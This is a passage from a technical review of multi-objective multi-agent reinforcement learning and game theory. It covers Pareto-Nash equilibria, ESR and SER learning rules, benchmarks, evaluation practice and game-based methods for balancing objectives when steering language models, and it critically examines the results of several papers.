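Lin and colleagues tested a simplified version in four environments, each with two agents, two objectives and valuable options that random exploration almost never finds. In one, two predators share the rewards of a hunt, but each is penalized for its own movement. Small prey lives nearby, while a stag that gives ten times the reward roams a distant den. In another, which simulates traffic, an intersection has to keep the main road green for 20 steps before it joins a fast "green wave". The other two are a race for resources and a repeated negotiation.

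They compared the two-phase method with four others. One explored at random in the first phase, one trained with fixed equal weights, and two trained each agent independently with random weights, one with an exploration bonus and one without. They trained each method 10 times and tested each run on 60 sets of weights. The table compares the two-phase method with the best result from the other four, which does not always come from the same method.

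| Environment | Nash gap: two-phase | Nash gap: best alternative | Average utility: two-phase | Average utility: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators | 10.5 | 25.5 | 19.2 | 4.4 |
| Traffic | 7.1 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 8.1 |
| Resource race | 3.1 | 15.5 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| Negotiation | 5.8 | 18.5 | 77.9 | 61.9 |

The two-phase method's advantage came from exploration. The method reached the valuable options in 30% to 48% of its training episodes, while the methods without an exploration bonus reached them in fewer than 0.05%. When Lin and colleagues made these options easy to reach, the advantage disappeared. In the easier predator game, training with fixed equal weights had an average Nash gap of 1.66, smaller than the two-phase method's 6.78.

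The learned policies were still far from equilibrium. In the traffic environment, an agent could gain 7.1 on average by deviating, nearly half of the average utility. The true gaps may be larger, because the search for deviations could have missed better ones. The tested version used independently learning agents in its second phase instead of the exact equilibrium solver that the theorem assumes. With some weights, the two predators settled on a convention in which only one of them hunted, whatever their preferences. The experiments are good evidence for exploring before the weights are known, but they don't test whether the full algorithm is practical.

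### Users with nonlinear utility functions

A user's utility function may be nonlinear, in which case no single set of weights describes it. If every player uses SER and has a strictly increasing utility function, every Nash equilibrium is still a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because deviating to a dominating average vector would raise a player's utility. Each such equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium of some weighted game.

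The equilibrium is still not easy to find, because the right weights depend on the equilibrium itself. If the utility function is smooth, the weights are proportional to its slopes at the equilibrium's average payoff vector. In the gym example, the resident always runs, and an athlete who runs with probability x gets an average of (1 + 3x, 4 − 3x). The athlete's utility is the product p₁ · p₂, which is highest at (2.5, 2.5). Both slopes are 2.5 there, so the weights are equal, but a designer would have to know the equilibrium already to choose them for this reason.

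Even the right weights don't determine which strategy is stable for the athlete's utility function. With equal weights, the athlete's weighted sum is 2.5 for every x, so a solver could return any mixture, including one where the athlete always runs. With any other weights, the athlete would either always run or always lift. All of these strategies are Pareto-Nash equilibria when the resident always runs, but only one is stable for the athlete's utility function. A designer who learns the utility functions later should therefore check whether each candidate is stable under them.

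A player whose utility function is not strictly increasing can settle for a dominated vector. For example, a player whose utility is the minimum of its objectives is indifferent between (5, 5) and (5, 9). Equilibria under this utility are still weak Pareto-Nash equilibria, because improving every objective raises the minimum.

Under ESR, the connection fails even for strictly increasing utility functions. Lin and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose payoffs are (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the utility function √p₁ + √p₂. An ESR player chooses the first action because its utility is about 1.26, while the others have a utility of 1. But an equal mixture of the other two has an average payoff of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4).

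They count this against expected scalarised returns (ESR), but the first action is right for a user who needs some payoff on both objectives in every run. Pareto-Nash equilibria are defined by average payoff vectors, so a designer whose users care about single runs shouldn't limit the search to them.

### Filtering by Pareto dominance first

Another approach is to discard every dominated outcome first and look for equilibria among the rest. For a single agent, this is safe under SER if utility is strictly increasing. Mannion and Rădulescu (2023), in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, tested whether it is also safe with two agents. Both players in their game receive the same vector:

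| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays L** | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| **Row plays R** | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

They used SER with two kinds of utility function, the weighted sum and the Cobb-Douglas function from economics, which is a product with adjustable weights:

$$u(p_1, p_2) = p_1^{\,w}\, p_2^{\,1-w}$$

For each kind of utility function, they searched a grid of 10,201 joint strategies for equilibria under 10,201 pairs of weights. They then checked which equilibria were Pareto-optimal among all joint strategies. With weighted sums, every pair of weights had at least one Pareto-optimal equilibrium. With Cobb-Douglas utilities, some pairs had none, so filtering for Pareto-optimality first would have removed every equilibrium for those pairs.

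Mannion and Rădulescu showed this numerically and left a proof for later, but one case is easy to verify by hand. Suppose the row player's weight on the first objective is 0.1 and the column player's is 0.58. In the only equilibrium, the row player always chooses R and the column player chooses L with probability 0.45, which gives an average payoff of (1.45, 2.1). If they instead chose L with probabilities 0.2 and 0.38 respectively, they would average about (1.456, 2.116), which is better on both objectives. The filter would discard the equilibrium because of this tiny improvement, even though the improved outcome isn't stable.

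This result is compatible with the theorem about Pareto-Nash equilibria. Both players have to change their strategies to reach the better outcome, whereas a Pareto-Nash equilibrium considers only changes by one player, so the equilibrium at (1.45, 2.1) is still a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Mannion and Rădulescu take their findings as support for starting from utility functions. The findings are a good argument against filtering joint outcomes, but a filter that considers each player's own deviations would keep every SER equilibrium when utilities are strictly increasing.

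Strongly opposed preferences caused a different problem. When the row player cares only about the first objective and the column player only about the second, the column player always chooses R, and the row player gets 1 on the first objective whatever it does. By also choosing R, the row player could raise the second objective from 2 to 3 without lowering the first. In 100 trials with learning agents, 34% ended at (1, 2) and none at (1, 3). The outcome (1, 2) is a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium but not a full one. It is stable only because the row player gives the second objective no weight, and any positive weight would make it choose R.

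### Changing the weights during play

Weights can also influence which equilibrium the players reach. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) studies a player who knows its true weights but may learn with different ones. Its opponent is also learning, so when the player behaves differently, the opponent's response can change too.

The method has two levels. The outer level picks one set of weights from a short list and keeps it for a block of rounds. Within the block, the inner level learns which actions do well under those weights, using only the payoffs of the actions it plays. At the end, the outer level scores the block with the player's true weights and becomes more likely to pick weights that led to good results.

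Asadollahi and colleagues tried this on a game in which two players want to coordinate on B or S. The vectors have four components, with the player's true weights covering the first two and the opponent's the last two. If both choose B, the player gets 1.41 and the opponent gets 0.71. If both choose S, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both get zero.

One set of weights on the player's list was (½, ½, −½, −½), which counts the opponent's objectives as losses. With these weights, the player gets ½ when both choose B, −½ when both choose S, and 0 otherwise, so B is better whatever the opponent does. A player who learns with these weights moves towards B, and the opponent learns to choose B too.

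Each of the 1,000 runs had 10,000 rounds, in blocks of 500. When both players learned with fixed true weights, 53% of runs ended with both choosing B and 47% with both choosing S. When the player adapted its weights, 82% ended at B, 9% at S and 9% at neither.

The theoretical results concern regret, which measures how much worse the method does than the best fixed choice in hindsight. For T rounds in h blocks, Asadollahi and colleagues bound the total regret by

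$$C_1\sqrt{h} + C_2\sqrt{hT}$$

where the first term comes from the outer level and the second from the inner level. Both constants grow with the number of objectives and the size of the payoffs. C₁ also grows with the number of weight vectors on the list, and C₂ with the player's number of actions. Asadollahi and colleagues describe both terms as sublinear, meaning that average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But with a fixed block length, h is proportional to T, so the second term grows in proportion to T as well. Blocks would have to get longer as T increases for the average to shrink.

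The bound also uses losses estimated from what happened, which don't account for how the opponent would have reacted to other choices. It therefore doesn't prove that the player can steer the opponent. The evidence for steering comes from simulations of this one game, in which an adaptive player played against an ordinary learner. If both players used weights that made their own favourite action dominant, one would choose B and the other S, and both would get nothing.

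## Training the agents by reinforcement learning

The solvers in the previous sections need a payoff table or a model of the game, and many games are too large for either. In such games, each agent can learn from experience. An ordinary learning rule is enough if the agent's utility function is a weighted sum, but a nonlinear function requires changes to the rule, which differ between ESR and SER.

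### A learning rule for each criterion

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. With a weighted sum, the agent multiplies each reward vector **r** by the weights **w** as it arrives and then learns as usual:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

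Here s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects at each step. The rule works because adding up the rewards and then taking their weighted sum gives the same result as taking the weighted sum at each step and adding up the results. Rewards from earlier steps add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them.

Under ESR with a nonlinear utility function, the best action can depend on the rewards already received. Suppose a run has two steps without discounting, and the utility is p₁ · p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the total rewards for the two objectives. In the first step, the agent receives (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability. In the second, it chooses one of the same two vectors. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the other vector and always finish with (2, 2), which has utility 4. Without this memory,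 it finishes half the time with (4, 0) or (0, 4), which have utility 0, so its expected utility is only 2.

The remedy is to make the accumulated reward part of the state. Let **c** be the discounted total before step t, and **c′** = **c** + γᵗ**r** the total after it. The rule becomes

$$Q(s,\mathbf{c},a) \leftarrow Q(s,\mathbf{c},a) + \alpha\big[y - Q(s,\mathbf{c},a)\big], \qquad y = \begin{cases} u(\mathbf{c}') & \text{if the run ends} \\ \max_{a'} Q(s',\mathbf{c}',a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

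The next value is not multiplied by γ because **c′** already includes the discounting. If γ is below 1, the state must also include the step number. The larger state slows learning. With two objectives, ten steps and rewards of 0 or 1, each original state can have 121 different totals.

Like Lin and colleagues, Rădulescu instead describes ESR as applying the utility function after each time step. In the two-step example, every reward would then have a utility of zero, so the agent would have nothing to learn from.

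Under SER, the agent has to estimate the expected vector before it applies the utility function. Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020), in *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, give a rule for one-shot games that the players repeat. The agent keeps a vector **Q**(a) for each action and a policy π with adjustable parameters θ. After each play, it updates the vector for the action it took and then the policy:

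$$\mathbf{Q}(a) \leftarrow \mathbf{Q}(a) + \alpha_Q\big(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{Q}(a)\big)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta\, \nabla_\theta\, u\Big(\sum_{b} \pi(b \mid \theta)\, \mathbf{Q}(b)\Big)$$

This is an actor-critic method, in which the policy is the actor and the value estimates are the critic.

The policy update is equivalent to learning with a weighted sum whose weights are the slopes of the utility function at the current average payoffs, so the weights change as the average changes. In the gym game, suppose the resident always runs and the athlete, whose utility is p₁ · p₂, runs 80% of the time. The athlete's average is (3.4, 1.6), so the weights are 1.6 for cardiovascular benefit and 3.4 for strength. Running is then worth 9.8 and lifting 15.2, so the athlete starts to lift more. When the athlete divides sessions equally, both are worth 12.5 and the policy stops changing.

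Like the local optimisers discussed earlier, a learner that follows the gradient can end at the wrong action. In the 2×2 game that has no SER equilibrium, suppose the column player chooses A 80% of the time. The row player should then always choose A, but a learner that initially chooses A with a probability below about 0.31 moves towards B.

The other agents are also learning, so the value of each action keeps changing. This makes learning harder under all these rules, as it does in games generally.

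### Learning where no equilibrium exists

Rădulescu and colleagues tested whether learning agents' strategies converge in the (Im)balancing act game, which has no Nash equilibrium under SER. Their agents estimated a payoff vector for each action, and a numerical solver found the mixed strategy with the highest utility according to those estimates. The agents also tried random actions, with a probability that started at 10% and shrank by 0.1% of its value in every episode. Each of the 100 trials had 10,000 episodes, and each episode was one play of the game.

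The agents did not settle on a stable strategy but kept cycling among a few joint actions, mostly (L, R), (M, M) and (R, L). Exploration can't explain this, because by episode 5,000 the agents were trying random actions less than 0.1% of the time. All three give (2, 2), the column player's favourite vector, so the column player got its preferred outcome more often, but never permanently. The agents didn't settle in the version without M either.

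Rădulescu and colleagues then added the signals from their analysis of correlated equilibria, which recommend actions to the agents. The agents had to follow these recommendations for 500 episodes and could then choose freely. Agents that judged each recommendation separately kept following them, while agents that judged their average payoff over all recommendations gradually stopped.

The continued obedience is weaker evidence for an equilibrium than it seems. In the three-action game, the column player could have done better by mixing the recommended M with R. The solver could find such mixtures, so the agent probably missed them because its estimates were wrong. With this exploration schedule, an agent takes only about 100 random actions after episode 500, and about 33 of them are R. If its estimates started at zero, the estimate for R would have moved only about 82% of the way to the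 true value. With that estimate, mixing in R still looks worse than always choosing M.

In the two-action version, the agents' actions had nearly the same frequencies as the signal's recommendations. But the frequencies would be the same if the column player ignored the signal and played L and R with equal probability.

In a third game, which has equilibria, agents without a signal ended at (L, L), (M, M) or (R, R) about 95% of the time. Of these, only (M, M) is exactly stable. The column player can gain by leaving (L, L) or (R, R) for the best mixture, but its utility rises by only about 2% or 4%, which a learner can easily miss.

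### Modelling the opponent

The agents in these experiments treated each other as part of the environment, but an agent can instead model its opponent. In the first study of this idea for vector games, which Rădulescu summarises, agents estimated the opponent's strategy from how often it chose each action. This could benefit them significantly in games with a Nash equilibrium, but in games without one it had no effect at best and sometimes lowered their utility. A likely reason is that action frequencies describe the opponent's recent behaviour, which soon changes when there is no equilibrium.

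In the later study by Rădulescu and colleagues, an agent also forecasts how its opponent will learn. It doesn't know the opponent's utility function, so it can't calculate the opponent's next update. It estimates the opponent's strategy from 100 plays at a time, records how the estimates change, and fits a Gaussian process to up to 50 of these changes. It then improves its own policy against the predicted strategy. The agent also learns a separate payoff vector for every joint action, so its payoff estimates remain valid when the opponent changes its behaviour.

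The experiments covered five two-player games, with 30 trials of 3,000 episodes in each setting. When equilibria existed and both agents modelled each other, the agents were more likely to reach an equilibrium, and it was more likely to be a good one. When only one agent modelled its opponent, the outcome was more likely to be that agent's preferred equilibrium. This can harm the other agent, because the players prefer different equilibria in two of the games.

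Rădulescu and colleagues report that in games without an equilibrium, agents that predict each other's learning still reach "meaningful solutions that approximate equilibria". In one test, on the two-action (Im)balancing act game, each agent could see the other's policy and utility function. The agents cycled through all four joint actions, and predicting more of the opponent's learning steps brought them closer to using both actions equally. Using both actions equally isn't very close to an equilibrium, because the row player could raise its utility from 8 to 10 by always choosing the same action.

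### Communication between agents

In *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, Ropke, Roijers and Nowé (2021) let agents communicate their preferences through four protocols that draw on Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In a further protocol, the agents had to learn when to communicate. Across five games, communication could change the course of learning and lead to cyclic policies, which researchers had not seen in this setting before. Agents learned to communicate whether they were cooperating or self-interested.

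Whether announcing an action helps depends on how far the players' interests agree. In the commuting game with a weight of 0.7 on money, a commuter who announces a taxi ride leads the other to share it, which is worth −10 to each, compared with −12.5 for the train. In the (Im)balancing act game, if the row player announces L, the column player can reply with R. The payoff is then (2, 2), which is worth 8 to the row player, whereas L against M would be worth 10.

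### Benchmarks for games with many steps

One-shot games leave out changing states, partial information and long-term planning. To test methods on these, Felten, Ucak and colleagues released *MOMAland* (2024), the first public set of benchmarks for multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning. Its more than 10 environments differ in the number of agents, the rewards, the kinds of utility, and whether agents take turns or act at the same time. The tasks include drone control and robot walking.

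The library also supplies baseline algorithms, which combine existing multi-objective and multi-agent methods. Some of the environments have no known solution concept, so researchers can compare scores there but can't check whether a method has solved the problem.

Recent methods usually combine centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a critic has access to all agents' observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations. The next three methods all use weighted sums, under which ESR and SER are the same, so their results don't show how well agents would learn with nonlinear utility functions.

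### Using different weights to divide the work

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars at a junction without traffic lights. If both prioritise efficiency, they may collide, and if both prioritise safety, they may both wait. It is better for one to favour efficiency and the other safety. The paper's method, PCMA, lets agents learn different weights for the objectives so that they take on complementary roles.

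Every agent receives a shared team reward, for example for winning, and its own reward vector for objectives such as efficiency, cost and risk. A planner network draws weights **w**ᵢ based on the agent's local observation, and a policy network then chooses an action based on the observation and the weights. The policy learns from the signal

$$A_i = A^{\text{team}} + \lambda\, \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{A}_i$$

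where $A^{\text{team}}$ estimates how much better than expected the joint action was for the team, and the vector $\mathbf{A}_i$ does the same for each of the agent's own objectives. The planner learns from $A^{\text{team}}$ alone, plus a bonus when the agents' weights differ.

Wang and colleagues prove that differences between the agents' weights can speed up improvement in the team reward. However, they assume that each agent's weights differ from the average in a direction that helps the team, which is most of what they need to prove.

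The experiments compared PCMA with three standard methods, MADDPG, IPPO and MAPPO, which gave every objective the same weight. They covered eight tasks and used three training runs with different random seeds. In a task where two agents have to cover two landmarks, PCMA always succeeded, while the best alternative succeeded 80% of the time. PCMA's agents learned to favour different landmarks. In the drone task Catch, PCMA succeeded 94% of the time and the best alternative 87%. Some of the other gains were small compared with the variation between runs. In the walking task, for example, PCMA covered an average distance of 93.6 and the best alternative 75.0, with standard deviations of 31.5 and 21.3.

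PCMA uses the separate objectives only to raise the team reward. Only the bonus for different weights can stop the planner from reducing the weight on safety when this helps the team win. A designer who wants safety for its own sake has to include it in the team reward.

Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the user's trade-off fixed. The user sets weights for the team, and each agent learns weights of its own that guide only how it learns. The agents share one reward vector and act on local observations. Training repeats three steps:

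1. The critic estimates each agent's contribution to each objective. It takes the value vector of the joint action and subtracts the average over the actions that the agent might have taken instead, with the other agents' actions unchanged. If the joint action is worth (8, −3) for progress and energy, and the average is (6, −2), the agent's contribution is (2, −1).
2. Each agent applies its own weights to its contribution, and the result determines how its policy changes.
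3. The agents try out the new policies. The algorithm scores the results with the team's weights and adjusts each agent's weights in the direction that would have made the policy change more useful to the team.

In one version, each agent learns a single set of weights. In the other, its weights also depend on the current situation.

Xia and Herrmann tested both versions on four simple movement tasks, with task performance and energy use as the two objectives. They compared methods by hypervolume, the size of the region of payoff vectors that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. The version with changing weights scored 30% to 62% higher than agents trained independently with PPO, a standard policy-learning method. But it scored only 0.4% to 1.6% higher than MO-COMA, a baseline that estimates contributions to each objective without learning individual weights.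 In three of the four tasks, this difference was smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. Most of the improvement over PPO therefore seems to come from estimating contributions to each objective. Another baseline, MO-MIX, handles only a finite list of actions, so it can't be compared with the other methods on equal terms.

### Agents with private weights

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, study agents that each have their own reward vector and private weights. The goal is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can on average, given its private information and its beliefs about the others.

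They claim that Bayesian Nash equilibrium doesn't apply if agents know only that the others' weights are uniformly distributed. This is too strong, because the concept was designed for players who know only the probabilities of one another's private information. In the earlier traffic game, suppose neither controller knows the other's weights and both always split green time evenly. Neither controller can gain by favouring the main road, whatever its own weights, because the payoff from doing so is dominated. Their joint strategy is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

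Agents can still benefit from learning how others' preferences affect their behaviour. Li and colleagues' main method assumes that an agent's weights depend on what it observes. For example, a traveller who is short of time cares most about arriving punctually, while one who books early cares more about the price. After training, each agent acts only on its own observation. During training, the critic also receives all agents' observations, actions and weights. An attention layer, which learns how much each input matters to another, determines how strongly every other agent affects the estimate of a given agent's value vector.

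Li and colleagues compared this agent-attention method with five others in nine environments, using 10 seeds each. The alternatives included GPI-PD, which they adapted from single-agent learning, and a version that reveals all agents' weights to every agent during play. The table gives the average utility across agents and the hypervolume in six of the environments, and the best alternative in it is not always the same method.

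| Environment | Utility: agent-attention | Utility: best alternative | Hypervolume: agent-attention | Hypervolume: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 528.1 | 397.8 | 215.8 | 251.6 |
| Escort | 613.8 | 569.9 | 184.8 | 385.1 |
| Surround | 615.7 | 436.1 | 318.4 | 261.2 |
| Walker | −25.8 | −31.4 | 3,345.7 | 2,115.7 |
| Tag | −15.0 | −31.7 | 521.8 | 358.9 |
| Reference | −51.1 | −66.9 | 749.8 | 784.2 |

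The agent-attention method had the highest average utility in all nine environments. Some of the baselines were at a disadvantage because GPI-PD was designed for one agent and MO-MIX for agents that share the same weights. Neither measure shows whether the agents reached an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation has the highest average payoff but isn't stable.

### Judging a trained system

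After joint training, a designer can test for stability by retraining each agent in turn, with the others frozen, and measuring how much utility it gains. If the agent's utility rises, the system was not at an equilibrium, even if every utility curve was flat at the end of joint training. If its utility stays level, the search may have missed a better strategy, as can happen to a learner that follows the slope in the 2×2 game, so the designer should repeat the test from several starting points. During the test, an SER agent must be able to mix actions, and an ESR agent needs its accumulated reward as an input.

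Results should include utility as well as hypervolume, because the two can rank methods differently. Measured from (0, 0), two policies worth (10, 1) and (1, 10) have a hypervolume of 19, while a single policy worth (4, 4) has only 16. But a user whose utility is the minimum of the two objectives gets 1 from either of the first two policies and 4 from the third. The same problem appears in Li and colleagues' results on Escort, where GPI-PD had about twice the hypervolume of the agent-attention method but less than half its utility (269.0 against 613.8). During training, hypervolume that rises while utility stays level or falls is a warning sign.

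The utility curve also has to match the criterion the agents care about. In their third game, Rădulescu and colleagues used a signal that recommended (L, L) and (M, M) half the time each, and reported utilities of 14.99 and 5 for the two players. These are averages of the utilities of single plays. For agents that care about their average payoff over all signals, utility has to be computed from the average payoff vector, (3.5, 1.5), which gives 14.5 and 5.25.

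Several seeds are necessary because the same method can succeed in one run and fail in another. If 20% of runs fail, all the runs in a three-seed experiment will succeed about half the time, hiding the problem. With ten seeds, this happens about 11% of the time. Runs may also settle at different equilibria. The average curve then flattens at a level where no single run settles, and the band around it stays wide. Plotting each run separately shows two or more groups of flat curves.

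Cycling can produce the same flat average and wide band, because different runs are at different points in the cycle. In a plot of a single run, the action probabilities keep rising and falling, even after exploration has almost stopped. A moving average can hide the cycling if its window is longer than the cycle, so the designer should also plot averages over shorter windows.

Under SER, a cycle is not always a failure, because agents may alternate between two outcomes whose average suits each agent. The designer can check this by fixing the full sequence of actions of all agents but one, not just their average frequencies, and testing whether the remaining agent can gain by leaving the cycle.

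## Applying the approach to language models

Designers of language models must balance objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and cost, and several recent papers use games to do this. Most of these games don't have vector payoffs, and researchers use the word "game" for three different arrangements.

Each objective can be a player in the game, with all of them influencing one model. Each player then maximises one component of the payoff vector, so its own payoff is a single number. The players can also be several models, or a model and its user. This second kind of game has vector payoffs if each player has several objectives.

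In a preference game, the players are two policies that answer the same prompt. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer, so the two payoffs sum to 1. Without the penalty that most versions add for moving far from a reference model, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

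This payoff is one number even when people judge answers on several objectives. Suppose three answers score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) for accuracy, brevity and tact, and people prefer whichever answer is better on more objectives. The first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. No utility function of the scores can produce this cycle, but the preference game still has an equilibrium, which uses each answer a third of the time. However, the game gives a designer no way to change the balance between accuracy and tact.

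### Weighted reward models

Designers usually combine objectives without a game. They take one reward model, a network trained to score text, for each objective and add the scores with fixed weights. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for steering a model while it writes combine the objectives into a single criterion, for example with fixed weights. *GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early work on multi-objective training also relied on weighted sums.

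Write $q_i^j$ for the reward of option i on objective j, $w^j$ for the weight of that objective, and π₀ for the original model's probabilities. Designers usually subtract a penalty τ · KL(π‖π₀), where the KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities π depart from the original ones. The best policy is then

$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{0,i}\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j w^j q_i^j\Big)$$

The weighted sum combines the objectives linearly into one number, so ESR and SER are equivalent for the rewards. Like other weighted sums, it can favor responses that do well on only one objective over a balanced response. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give three responses with rewards (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With equal weights and τ = 1, the balanced response scores 4 and the other two score 5, so the probability of the balanced response falls from 33% to 16%.

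### Objectives as players

Chen and colleagues' method, CAGE, replaces the weighted sum with a common-agency game, which in economics means that several principals offer incentives to one agent. Here each objective is a principal and the language model is the agent. The game takes place each time the model chooses a token (a word or part of a word) from its 50 most likely candidates.

Each principal offers an incentive $y_i^j$ for each token, between zero and $w^j q_i^j$, the weighted reward. The model adds up the incentives for each token, giving a total $Y_i$, and responds with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{0,i}\exp(Y_i/\tau)$. A principal wants the model to choose tokens with high rewards, but it also pays for the incentives:

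$$u_j = \sum_i \pi_i\,\big(w^j q_i^j - y_i^j\big)$$

This is an ordinary continuous game with one number per player, and CAGE looks for its Nash equilibrium.

To find the equilibrium, the algorithm holds the other principals' latest incentives fixed, solves each principal's problem numerically, and repeats this until the incentives barely change. The best response also has a simple form that Chen and colleagues don't use. If $u_j$ is the highest utility that principal j can reach, it should offer

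$$y_i^j = \max\big(0,\; w^j q_i^j - u_j - \tau\big)$$

A principal therefore offers no incentive for tokens that are only moderately good for its objective. The model adds the principals' incentives to combine the objectives into one number. This sum is linear in the incentives but nonlinear and convex in a token's reward vector, so it favours tokens with lopsided rewards over tokens with balanced ones.

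The three responses above illustrate this if we treat them as tokens. With equal weights, each principal values its favourite extreme at 5, the balanced option at 2 and the other extreme at 0. In equilibrium, each principal has a utility of about 1.05, so it offers incentives only for options it values above 2.05. It offers 2.95 for its favourite and nothing for the balanced option, whose probability falls from 16% under the weighted sum to below 3%.

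CAGE is closest to ESR because it scores each token before averaging over tokens, but strictly it uses neither ESR nor SER. ESR applies a fixed utility function to a whole outcome, which here would be the complete response. CAGE scores one token at a time, and its cut-off for each principal depends on the probabilities of all the tokens.

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3 instead characterises the equilibrium policy for J objectives as the one that maximises the expected weighted sum minus two penalties, each multiplied by J. One penalty is τ · KL(π‖π₀), and the other grows when any token becomes much less likely than before. In the example, this formula predicts that the model keeps its original probabilities and nobody offers an incentive. That is not an equilibrium, because either principal could raise its utility from 2.33 to 2.73 by offering 1 for its favourite. One error in the proof is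 that it treats a term that depends on the policy as constant and drops it. The uniqueness proof uses a similar formula, which gives the same wrong prediction here. An equilibrium still exists, because each principal has exactly one best response, which changes continuously with the others' incentives.

Another theorem gives a condition for stability, meaning that small errors in the rewards cause only small changes in the policy. With two objectives and 50 tokens, τ must be at least about two million times R, where R bounds the gap between a principal's weighted rewards and its incentives. The experiments used τ = 0.1, so the theorem gives them no practical support.

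In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues steered Alpaca-7B, an older open model, towards helpfulness and harmlessness on 1,000 prompts. They compared CAGE with three other methods. MOD blends the outputs of models fine-tuned for one objective each. GenARM adds the weighted outputs of separate reward models to those of the base model. PARM uses one reward model that takes the weights as an input. The weighted reward in the table is the average of the rewards, weighted according to the user's weights.

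| Method | Hypervolume | Weighted reward | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | 261.3 | 0.795 | 67.0 |
| MOD | 114.1 | 0.513 | Not reported |
| GenARM | 110.7 | 0.506 | 22.3 |
| PARM | 102.6 | 0.502 | 14.3 |

Chen and colleagues describe the gains as more than 200% and 150%, but the gains over MOD are 129% and 55%. In a second task with three objectives, the weighted reward rose only slightly, from 0.684 with GenARM to 0.723 with CAGE. When the user cared only about harmlessness and humour, it fell from 0.907 to 0.810.

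These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the game. CAGE divides the incentives by 0.1, which multiplies them by ten, while GenARM adds its weighted outputs without this scaling. Stronger steering could therefore explain some of the gain. A fairer control would be a weighted sum with the same rewards and τ. All the methods also output the most probable token instead of sampling, so the equilibrium probabilities matter only when they change which token is most probable.

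### Models that choose whom to align with

*LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies a game whose players are several models that run social media accounts. For each of various groups of people, the designer fine-tunes a separate model on that group's responses. Player m then chooses how closely to align with each group by setting a list of weights **w**ₘ that sum to 1, and its answers follow the corresponding mixture of the group models.

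Each player has three objectives. It wants to attract large groups, give consistent answers and differ from the other players. Wang and colleagues combine them in a weighted sum:

$$u_m = \beta_A\, \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{w}_m \;-\; \beta_I\, \mathbf{w}_m^{\top} C\, \mathbf{w}_m \;-\; \beta_D \sum_{j \ne m} \mathbf{w}_m \cdot \mathbf{w}_j$$

Here **a** lists the groups' shares of the population, and the matrix C records how much their answers differ. The platform influences the coefficients β, for example through its ranking rules. For M players, Wang and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional values of the coefficients, there is at most one equilibrium in which every player gives every group some weight. In it, all players choose the same weights:

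$$\mathbf{w}^* = \big(2\beta_I C + (M-1)\beta_D I\big)^{-1}\big(\beta_A \mathbf{a} - \lambda^* \mathbf{1}\big)$$

The number λ* makes the weights sum to 1. If any weight comes out zero or negative, no such equilibrium exists.

The game combines the three objectives linearly, but this is neither ESR nor SER, because both criteria start from a payoff vector for each outcome and the inconsistency penalty applies only to a whole mixture. The game does have an exact SER version, which uses the identity game described earlier. A player's action would be to pick one group, the average payoff vector would list every player's weights, and each utility function would turn those weights into $u_m$. Since $u_m$ is concave in the player's own weights, an equilibrium exists.

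The inconsistency penalty does not do what Wang and colleagues intend. If $c_{ij}$ measures how much groups i and j differ, the penalty before multiplying by β_I is

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top} C\, \mathbf{w} = \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(w_i + w_j)^2$$

Suppose there are three groups and every $c_{ij}$ is 1. The formula gives a penalty of 2 to a model that consistently aligns with one group, but only 4/3 to an even mixture of all three. The penalty is largest for aligning with groups that differ most from the rest, so these groups predictably lose weight as β_I rises. Wang and colleagues present this pattern as a "tyranny of the middle".

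A group counts as excluded when its equilibrium weight is below 0.05. On a dataset of personality traits, exclusion occurred across 4.5% of a grid of coefficients for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and 0.5% for the ordinary version. For one trait and a 7B reasoning model, raising β_D from 0 to 1 removed most of the exclusion. But at β_D = 0 no player's utility depends on the others, so competition can't have caused the exclusion there.

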